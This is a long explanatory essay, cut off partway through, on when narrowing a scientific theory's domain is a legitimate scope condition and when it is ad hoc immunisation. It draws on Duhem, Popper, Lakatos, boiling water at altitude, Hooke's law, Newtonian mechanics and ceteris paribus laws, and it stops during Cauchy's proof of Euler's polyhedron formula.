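# Scope conditions and ad hoc immunisation: when narrowing a theory's domain is legitimate

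## What can a theory's defenders do when they meet a counterexample?

A scientific theory makes claims about a set of cases, called its domain. Sooner or later, someone reports a case in that domain that contradicts the theory, which philosophers of science call a counterexample or an anomaly. The theory's defenders rarely respond by giving it up. They may reply that the case lies outside the domain after all, or that the theory is sound and a supporting assumption was wrong. Replies of this sort led astronomers to Neptune, but have also kept astrology going despite many failed predictions. Since the 1930s philosophers, above all Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, have tried to work out how to tell good replies from bad ones. Artificial intelligence researchers now have the same dispute over whether to expect advanced systems to behave as optimisers, and which systems count as evidence.

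### The logic of a failed prediction

A theory by itself seldom implies anything that one can observe. To get a testable prediction out of it, scientists have to add supporting assumptions about the instruments, the purity of the sample, the absence of disturbances and so on. Each of these is an auxiliary hypothesis. Write T for the theory, A for all the auxiliary hypotheses taken together, and O for the predicted observation. A failed test then has this form:

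- If T and A are both true, O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- So T and A are not both true.

The inference is valid (logicians call the pattern modus tollens), but it shows only that at least one of T and A is false. A is usually a long list of assumptions, A1 to An, so a failed prediction means that at least one of n + 1 claims is false, and we cannot tell which by logic alone.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of the point that an experiment in physics can condemn a whole group of hypotheses but never a single hypothesis on its own, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book of 1906. He had first published the idea in 1894 (Brenner, *Holism a century ago*, 1990). In his main example, from optics, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right,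 a beam of light and its reflection should produce alternating dark and light bands in a certain arrangement. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also depended on many auxiliary assumptions, including that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who measures intensity by the mean potential energy instead can accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's assumption.

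Duhem compared a physicist facing a counterexample to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine every wheel, but a doctor has to guess where an illness lies from its effects on the whole body. Duhem thought physics was special in this respect. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving faces a much simpler test, although he granted that physiologists also rely on a good deal of physics whenever they read a thermometer.

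In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the claim from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He added that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Writers often combine the two claims as the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's claim does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjustments elsewhere. It follows from logic that an experiment never identifies which assumption is at fault, but not that a workable replacement exists for the assumption one would prefer to blame. In Neumann's case, Poincaré had to find one.

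Which theory a counterexample counts against is itself a matter of decision. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined astronomers who track the satellites of a distant radio star with a radio telescope and get positions that contradict their best theory of gravitation. They could conclude that this theory is false, but they could equally keep it and conclude that something is wrong with radio optics, the theory on which the telescope's readings depend. Lakatos remarked that the Duhem–Quine argument raises this problem but does not solve it.

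### Boiling water on a mountain

A simple example makes the possible replies easier to compare. Suppose a walker tests the schoolbook law "water boils at 100 °C" in the mountains. The US Department of Agriculture's guide *High Altitude Cooking* gives the boiling point as 212 °F (100 °C) at sea level but about 198 °F (92 °C) at 7,500 feet (roughly 2,300 metres). At that height, the walker's thermometer shows about 92 °C where the law implies 100 °C. The gap is wider at 14,000 feet (about 4,300 metres), where the University of Illinois' *Taylor Made* reports a boiling point of 186 °F (86 °C) for a peak in the San Juan Mountains.

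A defender of the law can reject the reading, since the thermometer may be faulty or the walker may have misread it. This is reasonable for a single reading, and Popper allowed it in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), because a measurement that nobody can repeat may have been an error. Rejecting the reading stops being reasonable once other people with other thermometers also get 92 °C.

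The defender can instead accept the reading and blame an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the assumption that the water was pure. Alcohol in the water, for example, would lower its boiling point. This excuse has the merit of being testable, since anyone can purify the water and boil it again. If the purified water also boils at 92 °C, the defender has to withdraw the excuse or think of another, and there is no logical limit to how many excuses can be tried.

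A quicker option is to exclude the counterexample. The law becomes "water boils at 100 °C, except on mountains", and no reading from a mountain can contradict it. Most people would call this change ad hoc, Latin for "for this". As a criticism, the term means that someone has changed a theory only to remove a particular difficulty; philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with doing so. The exception isn't false, but it gives no boiling point for mountains and doesn't explain why mountains matter. It also doesn't specify how high a hill has to be to count, which matters because water already boils at 98 °C (208 °F) at 2,000 feet.

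The remaining option is to find out why mountains are an exception. Air pressure falls with height, from 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level to 12.3 at 5,000 feet and 10.2 at 10,000 feet, according to USDA figures. The defender can therefore restate the law as "at standard pressure (one atmosphere), water boils at 100 °C." "At standard pressure" is a scope condition, a stated condition that a case must meet for the theory to apply. Taken alone, it excludes more cases than "except on mountains" did, because it also excludes pressure cookers and, strictly speaking, water boiled at sea level when the air pressure is low.

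A rule for the cases removed makes up for the loss. Water boils when its vapour pressure, which rises with temperature, equals the pressure of the surroundings, as Boston University's *How to boil water at room temperature* explains, so it boils at a lower temperature when the outside pressure is lower. For cooks, the rule is that the boiling point drops by just under 1 °F for every 500 feet of altitude. Extending the rate between sea level and 7,500 feet to 14,000 feet gives 186 °F, which is the Illinois figure.

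An example with a vacuum chamber shows how much the replies differ. Suppose someone in a laboratory at sea level puts a beaker of pure water at 20 °C under a bell jar and starts pumping out the air.

| Reply to the mountain reading | The law afterwards | What follows for the beaker |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the reading | Water boils at 100 °C | It will not boil at 20 °C |
| Blame the water | Pure water boils at 100 °C | It will not boil at 20 °C |
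| Exclude the case | Water boils at 100 °C, except on mountains | It will not boil at 20 °C, since the laboratory is not on a mountain |
| State a scope condition only | At standard pressure, water boils at 100 °C | Nothing |
| State a scope condition and a pressure rule | As above; at any other pressure, water boils when its vapour pressure equals that pressure | It will boil at 20 °C once the pressure has fallen far enough |

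Water at 20 °C in the beaker boils when the pressure falls to 17.5 torr, its vapour pressure at that temperature according to Science Notes' *How to Boil Water at Room Temperature*. The standard atmosphere is 760 torr. In Ohio State University's *Boiling water at RT* (2019), a set of notes for a lecture demonstration, the lecturer puts a hand into the boiling water. If the pump keeps running, the water cools as it boils and eventually freezes, as Indiana University's *Boiling at a Reduced Pressure* (2017) describes. Three of the replies therefore lead to a false prediction, and the bare scope condition leads to none. Only the scope condition with its rule gives the right prediction, and it does so for a case unrelated to the walker's difficulty.

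The rule also turned out to be useful. Fahrenheit had noticed that the boiling point depends on air pressure, and De Luc and De Saussure, two Genevan naturalists, built apparatus to measure the effect at great heights. Forbes, in *On the Determination of Heights, by the Boiling Point of Water*, credits them with the idea that a thermometer could replace the barometer. A traveller with a pot and a thermometer could then estimate a mountain's height from the same readings that had contradicted the schoolbook law.

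The law needs more conditions than standard pressure, though. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2007) collected many results at normal pressure that don't fit it. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and at 101.2 °C in a glass one. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the dissolved air out of the water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled off explosively. Chang repeated the experiment with an easier way of removing the air, and his water reached 108 to 109 °C.

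A defender could add more conditions about the vessel and the air in the water. Chemists have a neater solution, which is to define the "normal boiling point" as the temperature at which the vapour pressure is one atmosphere. On this definition De Luc's flask is no counterexample, because shaking the air out of water does not change the temperature at which its vapour pressure reaches one atmosphere. This is not obviously an evasion, since anyone can still measure the vapour pressure of water at 100 °C and see whether it is one atmosphere. But the definition protects the law by weakening it, since the law no longer implies what a thermometer in a given pot will show.

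Chang points out that the people who discovered that water does not always boil at 100 °C used thermometers calibrated on the assumption that it does. He thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, but a stubborn defender could exploit it by declaring that "100 °C" means the temperature at which water boils. Any thermometer showing 92 °C in a boiling pot would then be wrong by definition, and no observation could refute the claim that water always boils at 100 °C.

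### Popper's conventionalist stratagems

Popper had opponents of roughly this kind. Conventionalists, as he described them in *Falsifiability*, hold that the laws of nature are free human creations, and that these laws settle what counts as a correct measurement in the first place. A clock is accurate if it agrees with mechanics, so no clock can testify against mechanics. Popper considered the position consistent and even "incontestable". His quarrel with it was about what science is for. The conventionalist wants a secure system, and Popper wanted discoveries, which meant welcoming the experiment that upsets the system. From the conventionalist's arguments he drew a list of four ways to rescue any theory whatever, and he called them conventionalist stratagems:

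- introduce an ad hoc hypothesis;
- change the definitions of the theory's terms, including those that people learn by pointing at examples;
- doubt the experimenter, whose observations one may dismiss as badly supported or unscientific, or even as lies;
- doubt the theoretician, on the ground that a cleverer one will some day derive the awkward result from the theory.

The walker's critics have already used several of these. Rejecting the reading casts doubt on the experimenter, and "wrong by definition" changes a definition. "Except on mountains" is not on the list, which Popper said was incomplete, but it is probably closest to the change of definition. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper gives the example of someone who believes that all swans are white, meets a black one and denies that it is a swan. Saying "all swans are white, except the black ones" removes the same bird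 from the theory's domain, but does so openly. Popper also quoted a much older warning, from a writer named Black, that fits scope conditions better than anything on the list: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

Since logic permits all these moves, Popper proposed that scientists decide to give them up, and he set a rule for each. Scientists may change a definition if the change is useful, but they must treat the result as a new theory and re-examine it. They may reject a repeatable experiment only on the basis of counter-experiments. They may not rely on promises of future derivations. They may add an auxiliary hypothesis if it makes the theory more testable.

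"Immunisation" has largely replaced Popper's term "conventionalist stratagem", which he himself called "very clumsy". To immunise a theory is to change or reinterpret it so that evidence can no longer count against it. Popper took the word from the German philosopher Hans Albert, who wrote in 1967 of immunising theories against criticism. According to a late note in Popper's autobiography, Arthur Pap had already used "immunization" in this way in an essay printed in 1963. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, uses "immunizing strategy" more narrowly, for arguments that defenders bring in from outside a belief system, and "defense mechanism" for excuses that are built into the system's own structure.

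### Why a general ban fails

If immunisation can make any theory unfalsifiable, it is tempting to forbid every move that protects a theory from a failed prediction. Popper reports that he saw early on why this would be a mistake. The planet Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers could have counted the theory as refuted. Instead they supposed that an unseen planet further out was pulling Uranus off course, and when they looked for it they found Neptune. Popper wrote quite openly that they had introduced this hypothesis ad hoc and had thereby immunised the theory, and he approved, because the hypothesis was testable and passed its tests. (His vocabulary wobbles here. In other places he used "ad hoc" as a reproach.)

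Boudry observes that scientists routinely use auxiliary hypotheses to rescue a theory from apparent refutation. A philosophy that forbade this would condemn much of the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos made this complaint against the simpler versions of Popper's view, which portray too many scientists as irrational for keeping hypotheses that they should have regarded as refuted. A total ban would also have meant rejecting the law about water's boiling point as soon as it failed on a hill, before anyone had connected the boiling point with air pressure.

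Permitting every defence is no better than forbidding them all. Boudry describes an astrologer whose prediction from a client's date of birth has failed, and who then says that the stars at the moment of conception matter too. Hardly anyone can establish that moment, so the astrologer can use this excuse for every failure and ignore it whenever a prediction succeeds.

The form of a repair doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers who had predicted Neptune, later found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed a similar remedy, an unseen planet that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers dropped the idea, mainly, according to Boudry, because nobody could explain why such a planet would be invisible from Earth. A rule based only on the kind of repair would have allowed both planets or forbidden both. Popper proposed comparing what the theory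 ruled out before the repair with what it rules out afterwards.

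## When does narrowing a law's domain weaken it, and when does it improve it?

Popper's comparison depends on how much a theory rules out, which he called its empirical content. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he defined this as the class of the theory's potential falsifiers, meaning all the possible observation reports that would contradict it. The forecast "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" has no potential falsifiers and therefore no content. A completely dry day would contradict both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will rain tomorrow afternoon". A day with rain only in the morning would contradict only the afternoon forecast, which therefore has more content.

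### What a scope condition removes

The potential falsifiers of a law of the form "all A are B" are reports of an A that is not B. If we add a scope condition C, the law becomes "all A that are C are B", and only reports of an A that is C but not B contradict it. Reports of an A that is neither C nor B contradicted the old law but are compatible with the new one. A scope condition therefore never adds potential falsifiers, and it removes some unless every A is C by definition. This is why the law about boiling water, once restricted to standard pressure, implied nothing about the beaker in the vacuum chamber.

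A law can lose content in its prediction as well as in its domain. Popper illustrated both with the orbits of heavenly bodies. "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in circles", which covers fewer bodies. It also has more content than "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses", because a circle is only one kind of ellipse. Kepler's change from circles to ellipses, taken by itself, therefore lowered the content of astronomy. He added other laws that made up for the loss, but nobody thinks he should have kept the circles if he had failed to find those laws.

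Comparing the content of two theories is harder when neither class of falsifiers contains the other. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, gives the example of two theories about penguins. On one, all penguins have light fronts, and on the other, all have dark ones, so each rules out something that the other allows. The same is true of the schoolbook law about boiling water and its repaired version with the pressure rule, since at 7,500 feet the old law rules out 92 °C and the new one rules out 100 °C. Popper's second method for such cases was to compare the yes-or-no questions that each theory can answer. By that method the repaired law matches the old one, because both give a boiling point for every pressure, while the law with only a scope condition added gives one for a single pressure. Bamford reports an objection to this method too, and says that philosophers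 do not agree on any general way of measuring content.

For a scope condition added on its own, however, the simple comparison is enough, and it always shows a loss of falsifiability. Such a condition therefore conflicts with Popper's rule for auxiliary hypotheses, which, as quoted in Maher's *Lecture 3 Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, forbids any that "diminish the degree of falsifiability". In practice, though, Popper accepted that scientists keep a theory after failed predictions when no rival predicts better, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

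### Hooke's law and the elastic limit

According to Hooke's law, the extension of a spring is proportional to the force on it. If a light spring stretches by 1 cm under a force of 1 newton, it should stretch by a metre under 100 newtons. In practice, 100 newtons would probably leave it permanently out of shape. Physicists therefore apply the law only up to a spring's elastic limit.

Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, takes this example from a later paper by Bamford. The restriction removes potential falsifiers, since an overloaded spring can no longer contradict the law, yet Smid knows of nobody who has called the restriction ad hoc. Engineers who design bridges need to know the elastic limit of their materials and how it changes with fatigue.

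The condition in "springs obey Hooke's law up to their elastic limit" is informative because people can identify the limit without checking whether the spring obeys the law. Smid describes the limit as the point at which springs stop behaving as the law implies. If that were all it meant, the statement would be close to "springs obey Hooke's law until they don't". But people can also find the limit by removing the load and seeing whether the spring returns to its original length. (Engineers distinguish this point from the slightly different one at which the graph of force against extension stops being straight.) People can also measure the limit on one piece of steel and expect it to be about the same on another piece of the same steel. Predictions based on either method could turn out to be false.

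A follower of Popper might say that this rescues his rule. Engineers did not only restrict Hooke's law, they added a good deal of knowledge about what happens beyond the limit, and the whole package may well rule out more than the original law did. This is a fair description of modern materials science. It is less help to the first person who overloads a spring, finds that the law fails and has nothing yet to put in its place. That person has a choice between a restricted law and one that they know to be false. Smid makes the point with a batch of bread that killed at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit in 1951. Anyone who had believed that all bread nourishes would have to exclude that bread somehow, because it did not nourish anybody. The exclusion can't be what is wrong with a bad repair, if every good repair contains it too. (Smid blames a missing explanation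 instead.)

Bamford has a more general argument against the demand for content. In Bamford's example, researchers watching a penguin colony through remote cameras accept, from a photograph, that one bird has a dark front and a dark back. They then discover that the film was defective, and their reliable pictures show only that the bird has a light front. The new report has less content than the old one because it leaves the colour of the back open, but it would be foolish to prefer the old one for that reason. Bamford adds that, on Popper's view, a scientist who traced an anomaly to an arithmetical mistake and merely corrected it would not have done enough to count as doing science.

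The discovery of Neptune may not even satisfy the rule. Popper said that the hypothesis of an unseen planet had increased the content of Newtonian astronomy, and the philosopher John Worrall credits the new system with extra content that astronomers could test independently. Bamford replies that they have forgotten what the hypothesis replaced. Astronomers had tacitly assumed that some number n of known planets noticeably disturbed Uranus, and they now assumed that n + 1 planets did. The second assumption does not rule out more than the first. The old system implied that no such planet would be found at the calculated position, and astronomers could have tested this by the same observation. Nobody would have looked there without the new hypothesis, but that makes it more useful to astronomers without giving it more content.

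The philosopher Alan Musgrave, a student of Popper's, also noticed this about Neptune. He proposed weakening the rule so that a repair must not reduce a theory's content but need not increase it. The weaker rule allows the Neptune repair but still excludes the bare restriction of Hooke's law and the corrected report about the penguin. It seems better to treat lost content as a disadvantage to weigh against the repair's benefits than to forbid it.

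### Newtonian mechanics at low speed

The best-known restricted theory in physics is Newtonian mechanics, which physicists now use only for speeds well below the speed of light, c. In this case the later theory, special relativity, gives the size of the error. For a body of mass m and speed v, Newtonian mechanics gives a kinetic energy of ½mv². Relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). When v is small compared with c, one can expand γ as a series:

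γ = 1 + ½(v²/c²) + ⅜(v⁴/c⁴) + …

Subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

kinetic energy = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v²/c²) + …)

The Newtonian formula is the first term and is too low by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². The table compares this estimate with the full relativistic formula.

| Speed | Estimated error (¾ of v²/c²) | Error by the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s, the Earth in its orbit | 0.00000075% | 0.00000075% |
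| 1% of c | 0.0075% | 0.0075% |
| 10% of c | 0.75% | 0.76% |
| 50% of c | 19% | 24% |
| 90% of c | 61% | 220% |

The boundary of the domain depends on how much error one can accept. Someone who needs kinetic energies accurate to within 1% can use the Newtonian formula up to about 11.5% of the speed of light. For faster bodies, relativity gives the right answer, as the pressure rule did for water on mountains.

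It is slightly generous to say that Newtonian mechanics is true at low speeds, because if relativity is right, the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy is wrong at every speed above zero, though only very slightly at most speeds people deal with. An accurate restricted law would be "below a tenth of the speed of light, the kinetic energy is ½mv² to within 0.8%". This version has less content than the unrestricted law in both of the ways Popper described, since it covers fewer cases and predicts less precisely. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, recommend being similarly plain about Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume at a fixed temperature. They call the law false because it depends on unrealistic idealisations, such as molecules with no volume, but add that for some gases, over some ranges of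 pressure and temperature, it is close enough for most purposes.

### Could phlogiston have been saved the same way?

Thomas Kuhn thought this kind of rescue was too easy. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he considered the argument that Einstein had not refuted Newton, because careful Newtonians should never have applied their theory to very high speeds. Kuhn replied that the same argument could save any theory that had ever worked for anything. His example was the phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. The theory explained why some things burn and others don't, and why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, since all metals were supposed to contain phlogiston. But metals become heavier when heated in air, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Kuhn said that nobody could have challenged the theory if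 chemists had claimed it only for the facts it explained well.

He also objected that if scientists claim a theory only for phenomena they have already observed, and only to the accuracy they have already reached, they can never be wrong, but they have no reason to investigate anything new.

The Newtonian boundary is easier to defend than a phlogiston one would be, because it follows from relativity rather than from a list of past successes. Relativity implies that the Newtonian formula will work for a spacecraft no one has built yet, and it also gives the size of the error. That error shrinks steadily with v/c, whatever the body is made of. Modern chemistry provides no comparable limit for the phlogiston theory. Tin gains about 27% in weight when it turns completely into tin dioxide, and a chemist could not make that gain approach a loss by steadily reducing some quantity.

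A later theory can sometimes provide a boundary for a discarded one without showing that the discarded theory was nearly right. "Losing phlogiston" corresponds fairly well to what chemists now call oxidation, so chemists can explain why phlogiston theory gave sensible answers about, say, smelting ore with charcoal. They could use this correspondence to restrict the theory roughly to questions about which substances react, leaving out questions about what they weigh.

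Kuhn also denied that the low-speed laws derived from relativity are Newton's, because "mass" means something different in the two theories. Newtonian mass is conserved, while mass in relativity can turn into energy. He may be right that the old theory does not survive intact. But both formulas give a figure for the heat released when a particle of known speed hits a target, and an experimenter can compare the two figures without settling what "mass" means.

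A more practical limitation is that such boundaries can't be drawn until a successor theory exists. A Newtonian in 1880 could not have used relativity to say where Newton's theory stops working. People defending a theory that has no successor have to set its boundary on other grounds, and they often do so through the wording of their assumptions.

### Three ways to mean an assumption

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge theories by whether their predictions are accurate, not by whether their assumptions are realistic. He thought that important theories usually have wildly inaccurate assumptions. He compared them to the formula for falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum and works well for a ball dropped from a roof, despite the air, but not for a feather.

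Musgrave replied in 1981 that Friedman had confused different things people mean by an assumption. For example, an economic model might start with "assume that the government's budget is balanced" when the government of the country in question is running a deficit.

| What the economist means | What the model implies for this country | What a wrong forecast there would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deficits are negligible: they make no noticeable difference | The same as for any other country | That deficits do matter, or that something else in the model is wrong |
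| The model applies only where the budget is balanced | Nothing | Nothing |
| We are ignoring deficits for now and will add them later | Nothing yet | Nothing yet, but the later version will have to get this country right |

Friedman's remark about inaccurate assumptions does not hold up well for any of these. An economist who calls deficits negligible means that they make no noticeable difference, not that there are none, and if the model works, this claim is probably true. If the assumption limits the model's domain, then the less realistic it is, the fewer countries the model applies to, which does not count in the model's favour. And if the economist makes the assumption only for the time being, they intend to replace it, as Newton did when he began with a single planet going round a fixed sun and added the complications later.

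Musgrave's distinction is useful here because the sentence in the textbook can stay the same while its meaning changes. Economists may publish the balanced-budget model in the belief that deficits are negligible and test it all over the world. If the forecasts then fail in countries with large deficits, the economists may reply that they assumed a balanced budget. They have then turned a failed claim into a scope condition without announcing that the model now covers fewer countries. If they say instead that they always meant to add deficits later, they are making the kind of promise about future derivations that Popper told scientists not to rely on.

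The change may still be right, since deficits may have caused the forecasts to fail. But if the model never applied to countries with deficits, its supporters have to give up its successes in those countries as well as its failures. Supporters who drop only the failures are doing what the astrologer did with the moment of conception.

### Conditions that nobody can list

Mathematicians can often write a theorem's exceptions into its wording and then prove what is left. Outside mathematics, often nobody knows all the exceptions. Economists teach that if demand for a product rises while supply stays the same, its price will rise. But the price may not rise if there is a natural disaster, if sellers haven't noticed the extra demand, or if many people behave irrationally, and the list could be extended indefinitely. The usual solution is to add "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*,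 to the law.

The philosopher Marc Lange put the problem with such laws as a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts discuss at length. The law is false without the extra clause, but adding the clause seems to make it mean only "the price will rise unless it doesn't", which is true but empty. The clause may therefore remove every potential falsifier, and with them the law's content.

Some exceptions to a law can be stated precisely. Lange discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, which fails if someone hammers on the ends of the bar. Earman and Roberts call "other things being equal" a lazy expression here, since physicists can simply say that the law holds for bars under no external stress.

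In *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) found a related difficulty even in well-established theories. If we break a bar magnet in two and hang the halves close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will swing into a straight line. They won't if another strong magnet is nearby, if there is a draught, or if the bar was so hot when it broke that the pieces lost their magnetism. The theory does not imply that these disturbances are absent, so a physicist has to assume it separately for each application. Hempel called this a proviso, the assumption that nothing is present that would affect the result, apart from the factors already taken into account.

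This goes further than Duhem's argument, because it means that even a whole system of theories will usually imply no observation until someone adds a proviso about the particular case. Hempel pointed out that empirical content "misfires" if we define it by the observations that a theory implies on its own. Strictly speaking, most theories would have no empirical content. So to compare a theory's content before and after a repair, we have to say which provisos we are holding fixed.

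Some of Hempel's provisos can be stated precisely. To apply Newton's theory to a double star, astronomers assume that the two stars are subject to no forces except their gravitational pull on each other. Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, so astronomers can state this assumption by saying that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. They don't have to list everything it excludes, from friction and radiation pressure to the influence of angels. Earman and Roberts conclude that the assumption is a condition for applying the theory in a particular case and not a gap in the law. They think that the basic laws of physics need no "other things being equal" clause.

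Blaming a violated proviso becomes a problem when scientists can't say what violated it. Around 1910 Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny drops of oil and found that they were always whole multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found charges that were not multiples of Millikan's unit, some of them much smaller than it. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that the drops had partly evaporated, or that the batteries had run down. Ehrenhaft repeated his experiments, taking great care to exclude such causes, and still got the deviant charges. Nobody has ever fully explained them. Other physicists could not generally reproduce them, Millikan's value worked in quite different applications, and Millikan got the Nobel Prize. His own laboratory diaries later turned out to contain deviant measurements that he had left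 unpublished, sometimes without even guessing at the cause.

Other evidence showed that Millikan was right about the charge of the electron, but what he did with those measurements is hard to distinguish from immunisation. Hempel says that scientists cannot make it a general policy to blame unspecified disturbances, because a theory defended in this way would no longer predict anything, and he cites Popper's conventionalist stratagems. He also observes that, in ordinary periods of research, scientists look only for kinds of disturbance that some accepted theory recognises. They will check for stray magnetic fields but not for telekinesis, since no accepted theory would tell them how to detect it or shield an experiment from it.

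### Can "other things being equal" mean something definite?

Earman and Roberts doubt that adding "other things being equal" gives a law a clear meaning in the sciences that use the phrase most, such as economics and psychology. In the strongest sense they can find for it, the law is at least approximately true in most of the cases scientists intend it for, and nobody can produce exceptions at will. The laws of thermodynamics meet this standard, because molecular physics gives "most" a clear meaning and makes visible exceptions extremely improbable. But physicists don't add the phrase to those laws, while economists and psychologists add it to theirs without being able to say what "most cases" would mean. Earman and Roberts regard such a law as "work in progress", a sign that somebody has found a rough pattern and hopes that a proper law close to it exists.

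Earman and Roberts also worry that if only the experts know what counts as an interference, and cannot put it into words, the experts might gradually change their minds about it to fit the results without noticing. Some critics accuse psychoanalysts of this. Earman and Roberts prefer claims that list their conditions. For example, they read Jeffery Paige's research on farming societies between 1948 and 1970 as a claim about how the political activity of cultivators varied with their economic relations to non-cultivators when other factors, such as the nearness of progressive urban parties, were the same. This claim has a definite population, period and set of variables, so it is clear what would count against it.

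Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey had suggested a different safeguard in 1995. On their view, scientists need not list the interferences in advance, but every exception must have an explanation, and whatever explains it must also explain something else. Suppose that demand for bread rises but the price doesn't, because an earthquake has closed the market. The earthquake passes the test because it also explains the cracks in the road. A factor whose only effect was to stop the price from rising would fail.

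Earman and Roberts show that passing Pietroski and Rey's test is not enough to establish that a law is genuine. Their example is the "law" that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball is an exception, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't conduct and some of its thermal properties. Every other sphere that doesn't conduct also has an independent explanation, so the law passes the test. It is still absurd, because being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The test remains a reasonable one for anyone explaining away an exception, including the astrologer, who would fail it.

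The wooden ball lacks a causal connection between the two halves of the law, and this connection is central to Strevens's account in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (2012). He thinks that a law in biology or economics is usually about a particular causal mechanism. "Other things being equal" limits the law to cases in which that mechanism operates successfully, meaning that its enabling conditions are present and nothing interferes with it or undoes its effects. "Other things being equal, ravens are black" means that the natural mechanism of raven coloration makes them black, so a bleached raven is not a counterexample. But the law could easily have been false, since biologists might have discovered that ravens are naturally grey and that the black ones are ill.

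Strevens imagines biologists who find a population of apparently healthy grey ravens and conclude that the law that ravens are black is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had prevented the birds from developing black feathers. He thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had been irrelevant to the law all along. If so, the law contained a scope condition about the pollutant before anybody knew the pollutant existed. Strevens accepts this, and says that scientists often do not know the full content of their own hypotheses.

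In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt published the periods of 25 variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud and showed that the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. Nobody knew then why these stars, the Cepheids, varied. Several times since, astronomers have found stars that looked like members of a known class of variables but did not fit its formula, and have moved them into a separate class once they understood that the mechanism was different. The excluded stars still had laws of their own. Type II Cepheids, for example, have their own relation between period and brightness, and are about one and a half magnitudes fainter than classical Cepheids of the same period.

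On this account, adding "other things being equal" cannot save the phlogiston theory. Phlogiston does not exist, so there is no mechanism whose successful operation could determine which cases the theory applies to. Hempel had said much the same about the theory's provisos: nobody can correctly state that nothing else is affecting the phlogiston in a body that contains none.

The weakness of Strevens's account is that it explains what a law means but doesn't let us judge, when we find an exception, whether it counts against the law. The biologists who gave up their law when they saw grey ravens were not unreasonable. If they had kept it because they thought some unknown factor must be interfering, they would have been right, but with no better evidence than the astrologer has.

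It also matters who decides which mechanism a law was about. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, a relationship called the Phillips curve. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. A mechanism does produce the relationship when people's expectations of inflation stay constant, so a defender could say that the Phillips curve is true, other things being equal. Strevens rejects this defence. He argues that the economists meant their claim to apply to the mechanisms actually at work in post-war Western economies, where expectations could and did change, and that the claim was false of those mechanisms. He is probably right about what they meant, but a defender could dispute it. It is harder to dispute which mechanism Leavitt's law was about, because she had pointed to 25 particular stars before anyone found an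 exception.

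## How did mathematicians deal with exceptions to Euler's formula?

Unlike biologists with a few grey ravens, mathematicians who restrict a claim often have a proof, which they can search for the step that the exception violates. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied how they do this through a long dispute about polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid on a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler, who wanted a way to classify polyhedra, noticed that V − E + F kept coming to 2. He admitted that he had no strict proof, but thought that so many successful cases left no doubt.

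Lakatos wrote his study as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, and put the real history in the footnotes. The conversation tidies up the order of events, but real mathematicians had held many of the pupils' positions, including some of the weaker ones.

### Cauchy's proof

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It has three steps:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it. There is now one face fewer, so if V − E + F was 2 before, it must now be 1. A cube becomes a flat network with 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
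2. Draw diagonals until every face in the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's network needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex, so again the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

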